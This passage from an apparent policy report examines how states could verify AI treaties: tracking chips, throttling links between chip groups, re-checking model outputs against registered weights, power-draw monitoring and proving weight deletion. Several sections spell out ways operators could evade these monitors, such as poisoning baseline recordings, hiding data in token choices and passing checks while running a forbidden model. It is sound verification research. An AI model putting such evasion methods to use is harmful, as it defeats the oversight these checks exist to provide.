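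So far, researchers have produced components rather than a working system. The company Mithril Security released AICert, a limited open-source tool that certifies how a model was trained. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and the time of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The data centre's owner would later have to show that its declared jobs accounted for all of that data. This method would help to check declared work and expose unreported jobs, but it does not deal with hidden chips.

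Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of secure devices and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range. In early 2025, most of the technical problems they identified were receiving little or no work.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can monitor chips only if they know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, whereas there are tens of thousands of data centres, most of which contain no such chips. About 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, but a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites, so an agreement might have to cover even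 sites of that size.

States could start by declaring their data centres and chips. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips, check the serial numbers of a random sample and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed chips. Scher and Thiergart think most of this would take less than a year to set up, if governments allowed the visits.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure version would take two to four years.

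Inspectors would have less to watch if states moved their chips into a few large sites. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require this. According to the draft, the large data centres should be fairly easy to verify because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. For smaller ones, the draft relies more on each country's own authorities.

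Nobody has a full list of the chips that companies sold before tracking began, so the first declaration would raise the same doubts as Syria's did. If the world's stock of chips kept tripling each year, these older chips would make up only about a ninth of it after two years. But the number of missing chips matters more than their share, and better training methods would let a party do more with each one.

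*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that others could usually detect a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s or more, unless its owner tried to conceal it. In that case, they could not rule out a site equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Under the assumptions used for Colossus 2, 10,000 H100s would take about two years to complete the run in the worked example, and 100,000 would take about ten weeks. A run ten times as large, which may be closer to what a new frontier model needs, would take 100,000 H100s two years. Hidden training is therefore a serious threat to an agreement that sets its limit well below the frontier or lasts long enough for training to become much cheaper.

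### Slowing the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart also propose a way to let a data centre run AI models while making it useless for large training runs. The centre's owner would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

The method works because training a model moves far more data between groups than running one does. When groups train one model together, each works on different data and calculates a correction for every weight, and the groups then have to combine their corrections. When they run a model, each group can hold a full copy and only has to receive users' text and send back answers.

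One example is Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. At two bytes per parameter, a set of corrections takes up about 810 gigabytes, and each group had to send and receive a set every 6.2 seconds.

| Activity of a group of 128 chips | Data per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Training by ordinary methods | 131 gigabytes |
| Training by methods designed for slow links | 13.1 megabytes |
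| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes |
| Reading text while running the model | 85 kilobytes |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much data as running the model. Researchers have found ways to combine corrections a hundredth as often and to compress them about a hundredfold. Together, these methods could reduce the gap by a factor of 10,000. Even so, the suggested limit would make training about 100 times slower, so a 145-day run would take about 40 years.

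Scher and Thiergart call these figures illustrative, and future training methods may need still less communication. Developers might also spend most of a training run's computation using models to write training data for other models, which the limit would allow. Images and video could exceed the limit even when the owner was only running a model.

A state could also undo the restriction by reconnecting its chips with faster equipment. The 2015 Iran deal had a similar weakness, because Iran kept most of the centrifuges it removed. Chips that physically could not train large models would be a more lasting solution. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work (March 2026) reports that the market for chips specialised in running models has grown since 2024. These chips would probably be inefficient for the longest stage of training, but a determined state might still use them for it, because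 they are not designed to prevent training.

A great advantage of slow links is that they are nearly ready. Scher and Thiergart's estimates of the time needed range from under one year to under two. But the method is designed to let owners run models, including stored ones. At the suggested limit, a group would need about 75 days to load a model as large as Llama 3.1, so Scher and Thiergart would let owners use fast links occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. An owner could also load a stored model at those times.

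### How long preparation would take

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that a stronger system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work.

These estimates are based on deliberately unfavourable assumptions: that developers could train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that methods would improve quickly, and that governments would use AI for secret work that the agreement still had to cover. However, the estimates date from 2025, and inspectors would now have many more chips to find and equip.

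The largest uncertainty is the trusted data centre where inspectors would re-run jobs and test models. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that anyone can build one. Both sides would have to guard the centre, probably in a neutral country, and each would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

Governments could begin verification sooner if they gave inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart point out that an inspector who can read the code running on a chip does not need an elaborate device to guess what the chip is doing. To protect secrets, the inspectors could live at the data centre for a time, with limited contact with home. Governments would probably accept this only if they were very worried about AI, and they would be most reluctant at military sites.

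The timing of the checks also matters. Inspectors could approve a plan before training starts, test the model during training, or examine the records afterwards. Developers may prefer the last option because it delays the disclosure of their newest work. But, as Harack and colleagues note, a party could then finish a forbidden model before anyone caught it. It would already have the weights when the dispute began, and stopping its chips would not remove the weights. Inspectors therefore need to detect a forbidden training run before it finishes.

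### Models trained before monitoring began

All the technical methods cover only what happens after inspectors install them. Sensors record the power that chips use from then on, and slow links restrict only future training. Even a perfect account of every chip's use from January onwards would not show what the same chips did in December. A developer might have kept records that help inspectors reconstruct earlier runs, but it would have made those records before inspectors were monitoring it.

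The preparation period makes this worse. If negotiators announced a limit and then took two years to install the equipment, each party would have time to train another model and store it. States could reduce this risk by starting with inspections and whistleblower programmes while engineers built the rest.

Monitoring designed to detect training could also miss the use of a stored model. In the worked example, 1,000 chips were enough to run 10,000 copies. Even when nobody is hiding a site, *How to Catch a GPU* expects others to detect it reliably only if it has at least 10,000 chips. Further training of a stored model might escape notice too. Harack and colleagues consider such training nearly impossible to govern fully once copies of the weights have spread, because small changes to a model take so little computation. Scher and Thiergart expect governing AI to be much harder when the danger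 comes from running existing models than when a party must first complete an expensive training run.

Harack and colleagues leave open how an agreement should treat models trained on hardware that nobody verified. An agreement could forbid monitored data centres from running any model if inspectors had not checked its training. Inspectors would then need a way to tell which model a chip was running. The rule would also exclude every model trained before the agreement, including the freely downloadable ones that many businesses use, unless the parties agreed on a list of exceptions.

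## Can a state show that it is not running a model it already has?

A state could probably show that a large, monitored data centre is running only approved models, although nobody has yet built the whole system that inspectors would need. It could not show that nobody was running a stored model somewhere else, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The evidence other countries need also depends on what the state has promised, since "non-deployment" can mean four different things.

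### Four kinds of non-deployment

A state might promise only that its developers will not release a model to the public. Outsiders can check this without the state's help, because people must be able to find a public model to use it. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One of the easiest to copy was the agency's database of news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts. Independent researchers could build one for AI without government consent.

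A developer could still serve an unapproved model under an approved model's name. Outsiders can sometimes notice this. When companies began serving Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, tests found that some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. The testers had a faithful copy to compare with, which a rival government usually would not have.

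A stricter promise would also forbid the developer from serving the model to selected customers. Inspectors would then need contracts, payment records and lists of who had access. More than 100 American institutions had access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, and a service of that size is hard to keep secret. A model whose only customer is an intelligence agency would be much easier to hide, especially if the agency ran it on its own computers.

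When a developer uses a model only internally, there are no customers to ask about it. Outsiders know that Anthropic's staff rely on its unreleased Model 2 because Anthropic disclosed it. Charlotte Stix and colleagues examined internal deployment in a 2025 paper. The problem may matter most when models do AI research and so help build their successors. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo says developers should be able to prove, for example, that the model they use for their own AI research is a particular model that has passed agreed tests. amodo supplies hardware for this kind of verification, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

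The strictest promise is never to run the model, even for safety tests. Any use would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge why someone was running it. But they would have to account for every group of chips large enough to hold the model.

### How inspectors could check which model is running

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a checking system for a company that fears a thief has taken control of its servers. Inspectors could adapt this system to an agreement in five steps.

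1. The developer registers each approved model. Inspectors record a cryptographic hash of its weights and note which software and settings it uses.
2. The data centre records every request and answer, along with the model's version and the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices a model makes as it writes.
3. Inspectors choose some of the records at random, and the operator can't predict which.
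4. An isolated computer that both sides trust runs those requests again, using the registered weights.
5. Inspectors compare the results with the recorded answers and investigate any large differences.

The fourth step takes less computing time than producing the answers did. A model normally writes one token at a time, but the trusted computer already has the finished answer and can process all of it at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the speedup at three- to tenfold.

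The system works only if nobody can alter the records, the operator can't guess which ones inspectors will choose, and the servers have no hidden connection to the outside. A company's security staff can meet these conditions in their own building. But inspectors would be working in a building controlled by a government that might be cheating, so they would need their own equipment to record the traffic.

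A state could use the hashing system in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to show that it is not running a model it already has. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and passive splitters in the optical fibre would let the operator check that no secrets were leaving with the hashes. A small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration device in a few months.

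### Numerical noise

The same model can give different answers to the same request, even with random sampling switched off. In one test, a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when the same request was run 1,000 times.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. AI chips add millions of numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. The effect is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

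Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with this by measuring how far each recorded token is from the one the trusted computer would have picked. A model gives every possible token a score. A common way to choose among them is to add a random number to each score and take the token with the highest total. The trusted computer has the seed, so it can reproduce the random numbers and calculate

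**gap = total for the token it would have picked − total for the recorded token.**

The gap is zero when the two tokens are the same. Rounding produces a few small gaps, while a changed model produces more and larger ones. Inspectors average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the average from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the operator was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then changed the models in several ways, and could recognise a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter almost perfectly from 300 tokens, about a page of text. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The basic method did not reliably detect a slight increase in the largest model's randomness at a false-alarm rate of 1% when honest operators could use different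 chips.

These experiments altered one model at a time and did not swap it for another. A swap should be easier to detect, because a compressed copy still agrees with the original on most tokens and an unrelated model would not. The hardest case is probably a stored model closely related to an approved one, such as a checkpoint saved before the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The two might answer ordinary questions almost identically, so inspectors would do better to sample requests that the approved model should refuse.

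Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster check, which compares some of the numbers a model calculates while producing each token. It detected the 4-bit version from just two tokens. But an operator could generate an answer with a forbidden model, run that answer through the approved model and record the approved model's numbers, which would pass the faster check. The gap method should detect this, because the approved model would have produced different tokens.

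### Exact matching and cryptographic proofs

More recent work suggests that inspectors may not have to tolerate rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs on Nvidia chips matched to the last bit if five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the weights, the software, the way the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of the five conditions, only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step.

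Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so inspectors would not need the same chips as the operator. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from part of a small model. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Most frontier models use this design, and Cankaya expects that extending the program to cover it would be straightforward.

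Exact matching would help greatly in telling closely related models apart, because even a small change to the weights should alter the last few digits of the output. It could also expose some hidden requests. If an operator added an unrecorded request to a batch, the larger batch would usually change the rounding of the recorded answers. This sign is unreliable for long texts, because batch size stopped making a difference when the models were reading more than about 4,000 tokens.

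All these methods require the trusted computer to hold the approved model's weights, which a developer may not want to put in a building it shares with a rival government. A cryptographic proof could avoid this. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes one for Llama 2, an older model with 70 billion parameters. The operator first commits to a fixed set of weights, which took 5.4 hours. It can then prove that an answer came from those weights, and an inspector without the weights can check the proof in 46 seconds. Running the model once and producing the proof took almost 14 hours, so this would be practical only for rare spot checks. The calculation was also divided into 163 pieces, and the proof covered only five of them. That would probably expose a different model, which would change nearly every piece, but would probably miss a change to a single piece.

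### Work that nobody recorded

Inspectors need surprisingly few samples to find false records. If a fraction p of the records are false and inspectors check k of them at random,

**chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k.**

If one record in 1,000 is false, inspectors who check 3,200 have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. Cankaya's estimates imply that about 30 server processors could check that many in a day for a model of frontier size. If only one record in 100,000 is false, checking 3,200 gives a 3% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need to check about 300,000 to reach 95%.

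But an operator can leave a forbidden model's requests out of the records instead of falsifying entries, and no amount of sampling will find the missing requests. Inspectors therefore also have to show that the recorded work accounts for everything the chips did.

Recording all traffic into and out of a data centre would help, because the results of hidden work usually have to leave it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is meant to stop those results from leaving, not to prevent the work itself. This works less well for AI research, because its results can stay inside. A forbidden model could write training data for another model in the same data centre, and nothing unusual would enter or leave until someone used the second model.

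An operator could also hide results in permitted answers by choosing among tokens that rounding differences could explain. Rinberg and colleagues found that their checks could keep hidden data below 0.5% of traffic, with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. A thief smuggling out a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of traffic a day would then need more than 200 days instead of one. These checks protect weights well, but they are much weaker against the use of a stored model, because its useful output is mostly text and 5 gigabytes a day could hold about 800 million words. If both sides recorded enough information for exact matching, they could close most of this gap.

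Inspectors could also monitor the current that the chips draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23 hours. A program trained on the current drawn while the chip was idle or running a model then flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work alone.

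The result depends on the initial recordings containing only honest work. An operator that secretly trained a model during them could teach the program to treat training as normal. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of honest work reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, with no sign that anything was wrong. Even with clean recordings, the method has been tested only in part for the purpose here, because Kimpson used one small model design throughout and looked for training, not for which model was running. A permitted model and a forbidden one of similar size and design might draw almost the same current.

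Power meters could in principle limit how much extra work a data centre did, whichever model it ran. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that limit from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. But the energy an operation takes depends on the numbers it processes. In one common number format, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An operator could keep its total energy use consistent with its declared work by doing that work at the low end of the range and using the energy saved for hidden work, which might take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

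| What inspectors have | Hidden work they could not rule out, as a share of the machine's declared capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy use and confirmation of the declared work | Up to 116% |
| The most extra checks considered, including re-running declared work under observed conditions | Up to 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work. Both figures are upper limits, and an operator might not be able to hide that much in practice. But Kimpson and colleagues found a way to hide at least 41% when inspectors relied on the power meter. Even 5.9% would be enough to run many copies of a stored model. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, it equals the full output of 5,900 chips, and in the earlier worked example 1,000 chips were enough to run 10,000 copies.

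### Small sites

All these checks apply to data centres that inspectors know about. The leading proposals concern jobs that use thousands of chips for months, but a stored model can run on far fewer. The 1-terabyte model in the worked example would fit in the memory of 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so two eight-chip servers could run it.

A state could use a model running on two servers to answer a weapons designer's questions or plan a cyberattack, though not to do the work of a large laboratory. Satellite images and electricity bills are unlikely to reveal the servers, since even an undeclared site with thousands of chips could escape notice.

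A developer could also use a small hidden site to turn permitted use into forbidden training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a developer doing 95% of the computing at monitored sites and secretly calculating the adjustments with the other 5%. A party with 100,000 chips would need to hide only 5,000. Inspectors might notice the monitored model changing, since each new version would need registering, but only if they checked the weights often.

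Scher and Thiergart see the same difficulty in any rule about how parties use a model, because inspectors must know about every copy that is running. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely. This could work for a model whose weights have never left the centre, but if copies already exist elsewhere, inspectors would first have to find them.

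### Evidence from people

Inspectors could learn from whistleblowers and interviews about sites and uses that no sensor covers. But running a stored model takes fewer people than training one, so fewer people could reveal it. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

A laboratory that secretly runs a forbidden model gains more from it if all its researchers can use it, but then hundreds of people may learn about it. The secret is safer if only ten people know. AI agents weaken this trade-off, because ten people can direct thousands of copies of the model.

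Staff may also not know which model they are using. Their employer could put the forbidden model behind the usual internal chat window and call it an upgrade. A suspicious employee could give inspectors a record of a conversation to test against the approved model. This would work best if the employee had the random seed. Without it, inspectors could measure how unlikely the approved model was to produce the text, but they would need five to ten times as much text to detect some changes. Karvonen and colleagues showed that an operator can evade this weaker test by adjusting the model's randomness.

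AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors in laboratories, where they would work alongside employees, question them, and have read access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. It argues that this would make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to conduct unnoticed. The inspectors should also be useful against internal use, because they could see which AI tools researchers had open and compare a project's results with the requests on record. They would be less useful against a small team working in another building.

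If an agreement allowed a model for some purposes and banned it for others, inspectors would also have to look at what people asked it to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests running classifiers over all requests, answers and uses of software tools to find forbidden research. This would be more intrusive than checking which model is running. It would also lead to disputes, because an experiment meant to make a model safer can teach its developer how to make it more capable.

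Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think developers could probably do this for current systems with a few years of work, but that it may be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. Such training would do little about models already in storage, because they were trained before the agreement existed. An owner determined to cheat could also probably train the refusals out of a newer model.

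Embedded inspectors are least likely to gain access to the sites where a government would most want to keep a hedge. In the LessWrong forum discussion *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, one reader objected that security agencies would not open classified sites or give up an advantage in such an important technology. Another replied that governments could punish states that refused access to visible sites. That threat has some force for a large, visible data centre, but a room with two servers might not be on any list of sites to inspect.

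### Comparing the promises

The three promises differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Non-deployment has more than one row in the table because public release is much easier to detect than internal use. The estimates for monitored sites rely on the optimistic assumption that sensors will work as well in a full data centre as they have on individual chips.

| Promise | What others can observe | Smallest violation they would probably see | Warning time | Intrusiveness |
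|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-development | Chips, electricity, construction and large teams | At an undeclared site, 10,000 to 100,000 chips, depending on concealment; at a monitored site, a much smaller job | Weeks or months, if they detect the run early | High at large data centres, low elsewhere |
| Non-deployment: no public release | Products, announcements and users | One public product | None before release | Very low |
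| Non-deployment: no selected customers | Contracts, payments and access records | A service with many customers; a single secret customer could escape notice | Little or none | Moderate |
| Non-deployment: no internal use, or no use at all | Records of requests, data traffic, power use and staff accounts | At a monitored site, hidden work equal to about 6% of capacity; at an undeclared site, 10,000 to 100,000 chips | Minutes to days, because the model is ready to run | Very high: inspectors may need to read requests and staff messages |
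| Non-possession | Declared copies and their deletion | Possibly none until someone uses or reports a hidden copy | None before use | Very high: a thorough search would cover every disk |

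## Can stored weights be destroyed, and can the destruction be proved?

An owner can delete a copy of a model's weights in minutes and could probably prove that a particular machine no longer holds one, but it could not prove that no copy survived elsewhere. Inspectors could use old records to check whether a developer had left a whole model off its list, though at the largest data centres an omitted model could fall within the margin of error.

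### Proving that a machine is empty

Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that records where the file is. The data stay on the disk until something overwrites them, and a cheat who controls the machine can make it falsely report that it is empty. Inspectors could cut the power, which clears the chips' working memory, and shred the disks. An owner who wants to keep using the equipment needs a way to show that it has been overwritten.

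In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed a three-step protocol for proving erasure on small devices, such as wireless sensors, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*.

1. The inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill all its writable memory.
2. The device stores the data, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The inspector asks for the data back and compares them with the original.

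If every bit matches, the device had no room for anything else, because random data cannot be compressed to free up space.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device return a short code calculated from the data. The calculation requires a key, which is the last part of the data, so the device must store everything else before it can start. With an ordinary hash, the device could do the calculation as the data arrived and store none of it. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about a minute and the fastest calculation took 28 seconds.

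Inspectors can also check a small random sample of disk locations. If a server with 15 terabytes of disk space still held a 1-terabyte model, the model would take up about 7% of the space, so 100 random checks would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one location that the server had failed to overwrite.

The proof depends on the inspector knowing how much memory the device has, on nobody having modified the hardware, and on the device getting no outside help. A device with an accomplice can pass the random data on, keep its old files and let the accomplice work out the answers. Inspectors could prevent this by cutting off or jamming all the device's communications. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces isolation with a time limit. The inspector asks for one random block at a time and rejects any answer that arrives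 late enough to have come from somewhere farther away than the device. In one version, the inspector sends only a short seed, and the device calculates the data from it. The calculation is designed so that a device that discarded a block could not recalculate it in time.

### Wiping AI servers

AI servers have far more memory than sensors do, and it is spread over many components. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes tests by the verification company Amodo, which used the method of Bursuc and colleagues. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, the engineers erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. They also measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and used them to estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. Disks slow down when they write continuously.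 One rated at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte.

A day is acceptable for a model that an owner is giving up for good. It is harder to ensure that the whole system is full of random data at the same moment, which is necessary because the owner could otherwise move the weights from disk to disk ahead of the wipe. In a data centre, that means wiping every connected machine together or unplugging them from one another. Inspectors might also use timing to detect whether a server is fetching data from another server, which takes one or two microseconds, or reading its own memory, which takes about a tenth of a microsecond. But Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, knows of no demonstration that inspectors can tell servers apart in this way, and unplugging the cables seems simpler.

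Some memory has to hold the program that does the wiping. Amodo expects to reduce this to less than about a gigabyte per machine. That is far too little for a frontier model, but a thousand such machines could together hold a 1-terabyte model, so inspectors would have to check that space too. Solid-state disks also have spare capacity that the computer cannot normally address, which Cankaya lists as an open problem. Some faster methods leave much more memory unerased, such as one described in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) that needs less calculation but erases only a small fraction of a device's memory.

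These are engineering problems, and a few years of work would probably solve most of them.

### Copies elsewhere

The proof works because a device has a fixed amount of memory, so filling it with random data overwrites everything else. Better engineering would not extend the proof to other machines, because nobody can fill all the storage in the world. If inspectors wiped every server a developer owned, they would see the same result whether or not an employee had a copy on a disk at home.

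The leading models also run in many places. Anthropic trains and deploys its models on three families of chips and has partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Inspectors would therefore need access to other companies' data centres.

Researchers have met the same obstacle in machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a model. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), the owner proves cryptographically that it produced new weights from the old ones by an agreed procedure. The method requires every later answer to come from the certified new weights, but it does not try to prove that the owner deleted the old ones. An agreement could similarly require monitored data centres to prove that they are running approved models, without requiring proof of what happened to the others. This would keep a forbidden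 model off those sites but would not prevent someone from running a copy on two servers in a basement.

Deleting a model's weights would be much stronger evidence that no copies remain if inspectors had monitored the model since its training. If the weights had never left a site where inspectors recorded all outgoing traffic, wiping that site would remove every copy. No existing frontier model has been monitored this way.

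### South Africa's uranium

A state could also leave a model off its list altogether. South Africa's nuclear programme is the best precedent for using records to check for such omissions. The country had completed six nuclear devices when its president ordered them dismantled in February 1990. By September 1991, before any inspector arrived, technicians had melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa joined the NPT that year. It declared its uranium but did not mention the bombs, and the IAEA had to judge whether the declaration was complete.

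The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but it had kept about 15 years' worth. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews published by an American government laboratory, former inspectors recall that the check was possible only because South Africa had done this. The inspectors had specialists, including the FBI, examine samples of the documents, and the ink and paper were the right age.

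The inspectors tried to show that the amount of uranium-235 that had entered the main enrichment plant matched the amount that had come out. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy". Much of the uranium had ended up in the plant's depleted waste, which its operators had never measured carefully because it was worth little.

One inspector therefore worked out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. He reconstructed 15 years of operation with a hand calculator, using records of electricity consumption, breakdowns and which parts of the plant were running. South African scientists explained unusual chemical losses, and he said he would have had "no chance" without such help. He learned the declared figure only after finishing his own estimate. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the two figures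 were consistent, and that further work on the records had greatly reduced the discrepancy.

By then South Africa had admitted to the bombs, in March 1993. A year earlier, the inspectors had found no evidence that the declaration left out any uranium. They seem to have been right, although nobody had told them what most of the uranium was for. One inspector recalled that the agency would have had to ask about this itself, because there was too much uranium for the country's research reactor.

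Even so, the figures were not exact. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, made an independent estimate of 735 kg, give or take 53 kg, expressed as uranium enriched to 90%. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, reports that the programme's seven bomb cores, one of them for an unfinished weapon, held 385 kg, or 55 kg each. Cochran's margin of error was therefore about the amount of uranium in one bomb. The IAEA had much better information, but it kept measuring traces of uranium in thousands of waste drums for years, which slightly raised the declared stock.

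The inspectors could do nothing comparable for the bomb designs. They loaded the programme's remaining papers onto trucks, drove them into the desert and burned them. When asked about copies, one inspector said, "we don't know". Model weights are more like those papers than like the uranium, because they can be copied.

### Reconstructing past training

Inspectors of AI could still follow the South African method to look for models that a developer had never declared. They would start with the developer's chip purchases and calculate what the chips could have done. Then they would subtract everything that the records explained:

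**unexplained computation = what the chips could have done − training, research and customer use on record.**

Electricity bills would show when the chips were in use. Staff could explain failed runs and idle periods, as the South African scientists explained chemical losses. If the unexplained computation was too small to train a frontier model, the developer's list would probably include every frontier model it had trained from scratch.

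The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The 7% margin is about the same as Cochran's.

| Chips at the site | Operations possible in a year | Hidden by a 2% margin | Hidden by a 7% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 5% of the run | 18% of the run |
| 1.5 million, like Colossus 2 | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 76% of the run | 2.6 whole runs |

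A developer that used 7% of its chips for a secret run would need almost six years to finish at the smaller site and four and a half months at the larger one. A new frontier model may take ten times as much computation, so 7% of the larger site's chips would complete about a quarter of the run in a year. Records are therefore good evidence that a small developer did not finish a secret run, and that a larger one did not secretly train one of the very largest models. They are much weaker evidence that a giant data centre was not used to train a model slightly behind the frontier.

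A margin of 7% might also be optimistic. Inspectors can track uranium through a plant by weight, but an idle chip produces nothing they could later weigh. The developer could also lie about efficiency. If its chips had averaged 40% of full speed and it claimed 35%, it would conceal an eighth of their output, which it might have used to train a hidden model. Power readings would not be enough to expose the lie, since the same energy can support quite different amounts of work.

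Digital records are also easier to forge than paper ones, because they have no ink to date. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that records hashes of a training run's files, but warns that the hashes offer no protection against an operator who controls both the files and the record. Inspectors would do better with evidence the developer does not control, such as the electricity company's meter readings and the chip maker's invoices. Cankaya suggests that developers register a hash of every checkpoint with an independent body during and after training. A developer that did this today could not rewrite its history later, although it could still leave a secret model unregistered.

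Inspectors will depend on whatever records developers happen to keep from the years before monitoring begins. An agreement to preserve logs, invoices and power data would cost little, and governments could make one long before they agreed on any limits.

Reconstructions of this kind would not reveal extra copies or slightly retrained variants of a declared model, because making either takes so little computation that it would fall within any realistic margin of error.

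### What deletion leaves behind

In 1993 the IAEA's team had to decide what counted as destroying a bomb component. One of its tests was whether restoring the item would be faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. South Africa applied the same idea to its test shafts in the Kalahari, which it filled with sand and barrels of concrete so that drilling a new shaft would be easier than clearing an old one.

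By that standard, deleting a model's weights destroys the model only if nothing left behind makes it cheaper to recover. Something usually does, such as the training data and code. *Unlearning at Scale* tests whether a logged training run can be repeated bit for bit. If this works for frontier models, a developer with a full log could recover the exact model it deleted.

Distilling a new model from the old model's saved answers may be the quickest way to replace a deleted model. At the speed in the worked example, 1,000 chips could generate a trillion tokens in 23 days, and all 100,000 chips could do it in under six hours. Nobody has shown that a trillion tokens would be enough to reproduce a frontier model, but a party that expected to lose its weights would have a strong reason to try. An agreement would need to restrict large-scale use of the model from the day the parties announced the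 deletion, and to cover collections of answers as well as weights.

Know-how is harder to delete than any file, though it may still be lost. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Drawing on interviews with American weapons designers, they argued that designing a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain from practice and cannot fully write down. Most later nuclear programmes took longer than the American one, although their designers knew that a bomb was possible and some had detailed information about it. If designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew.

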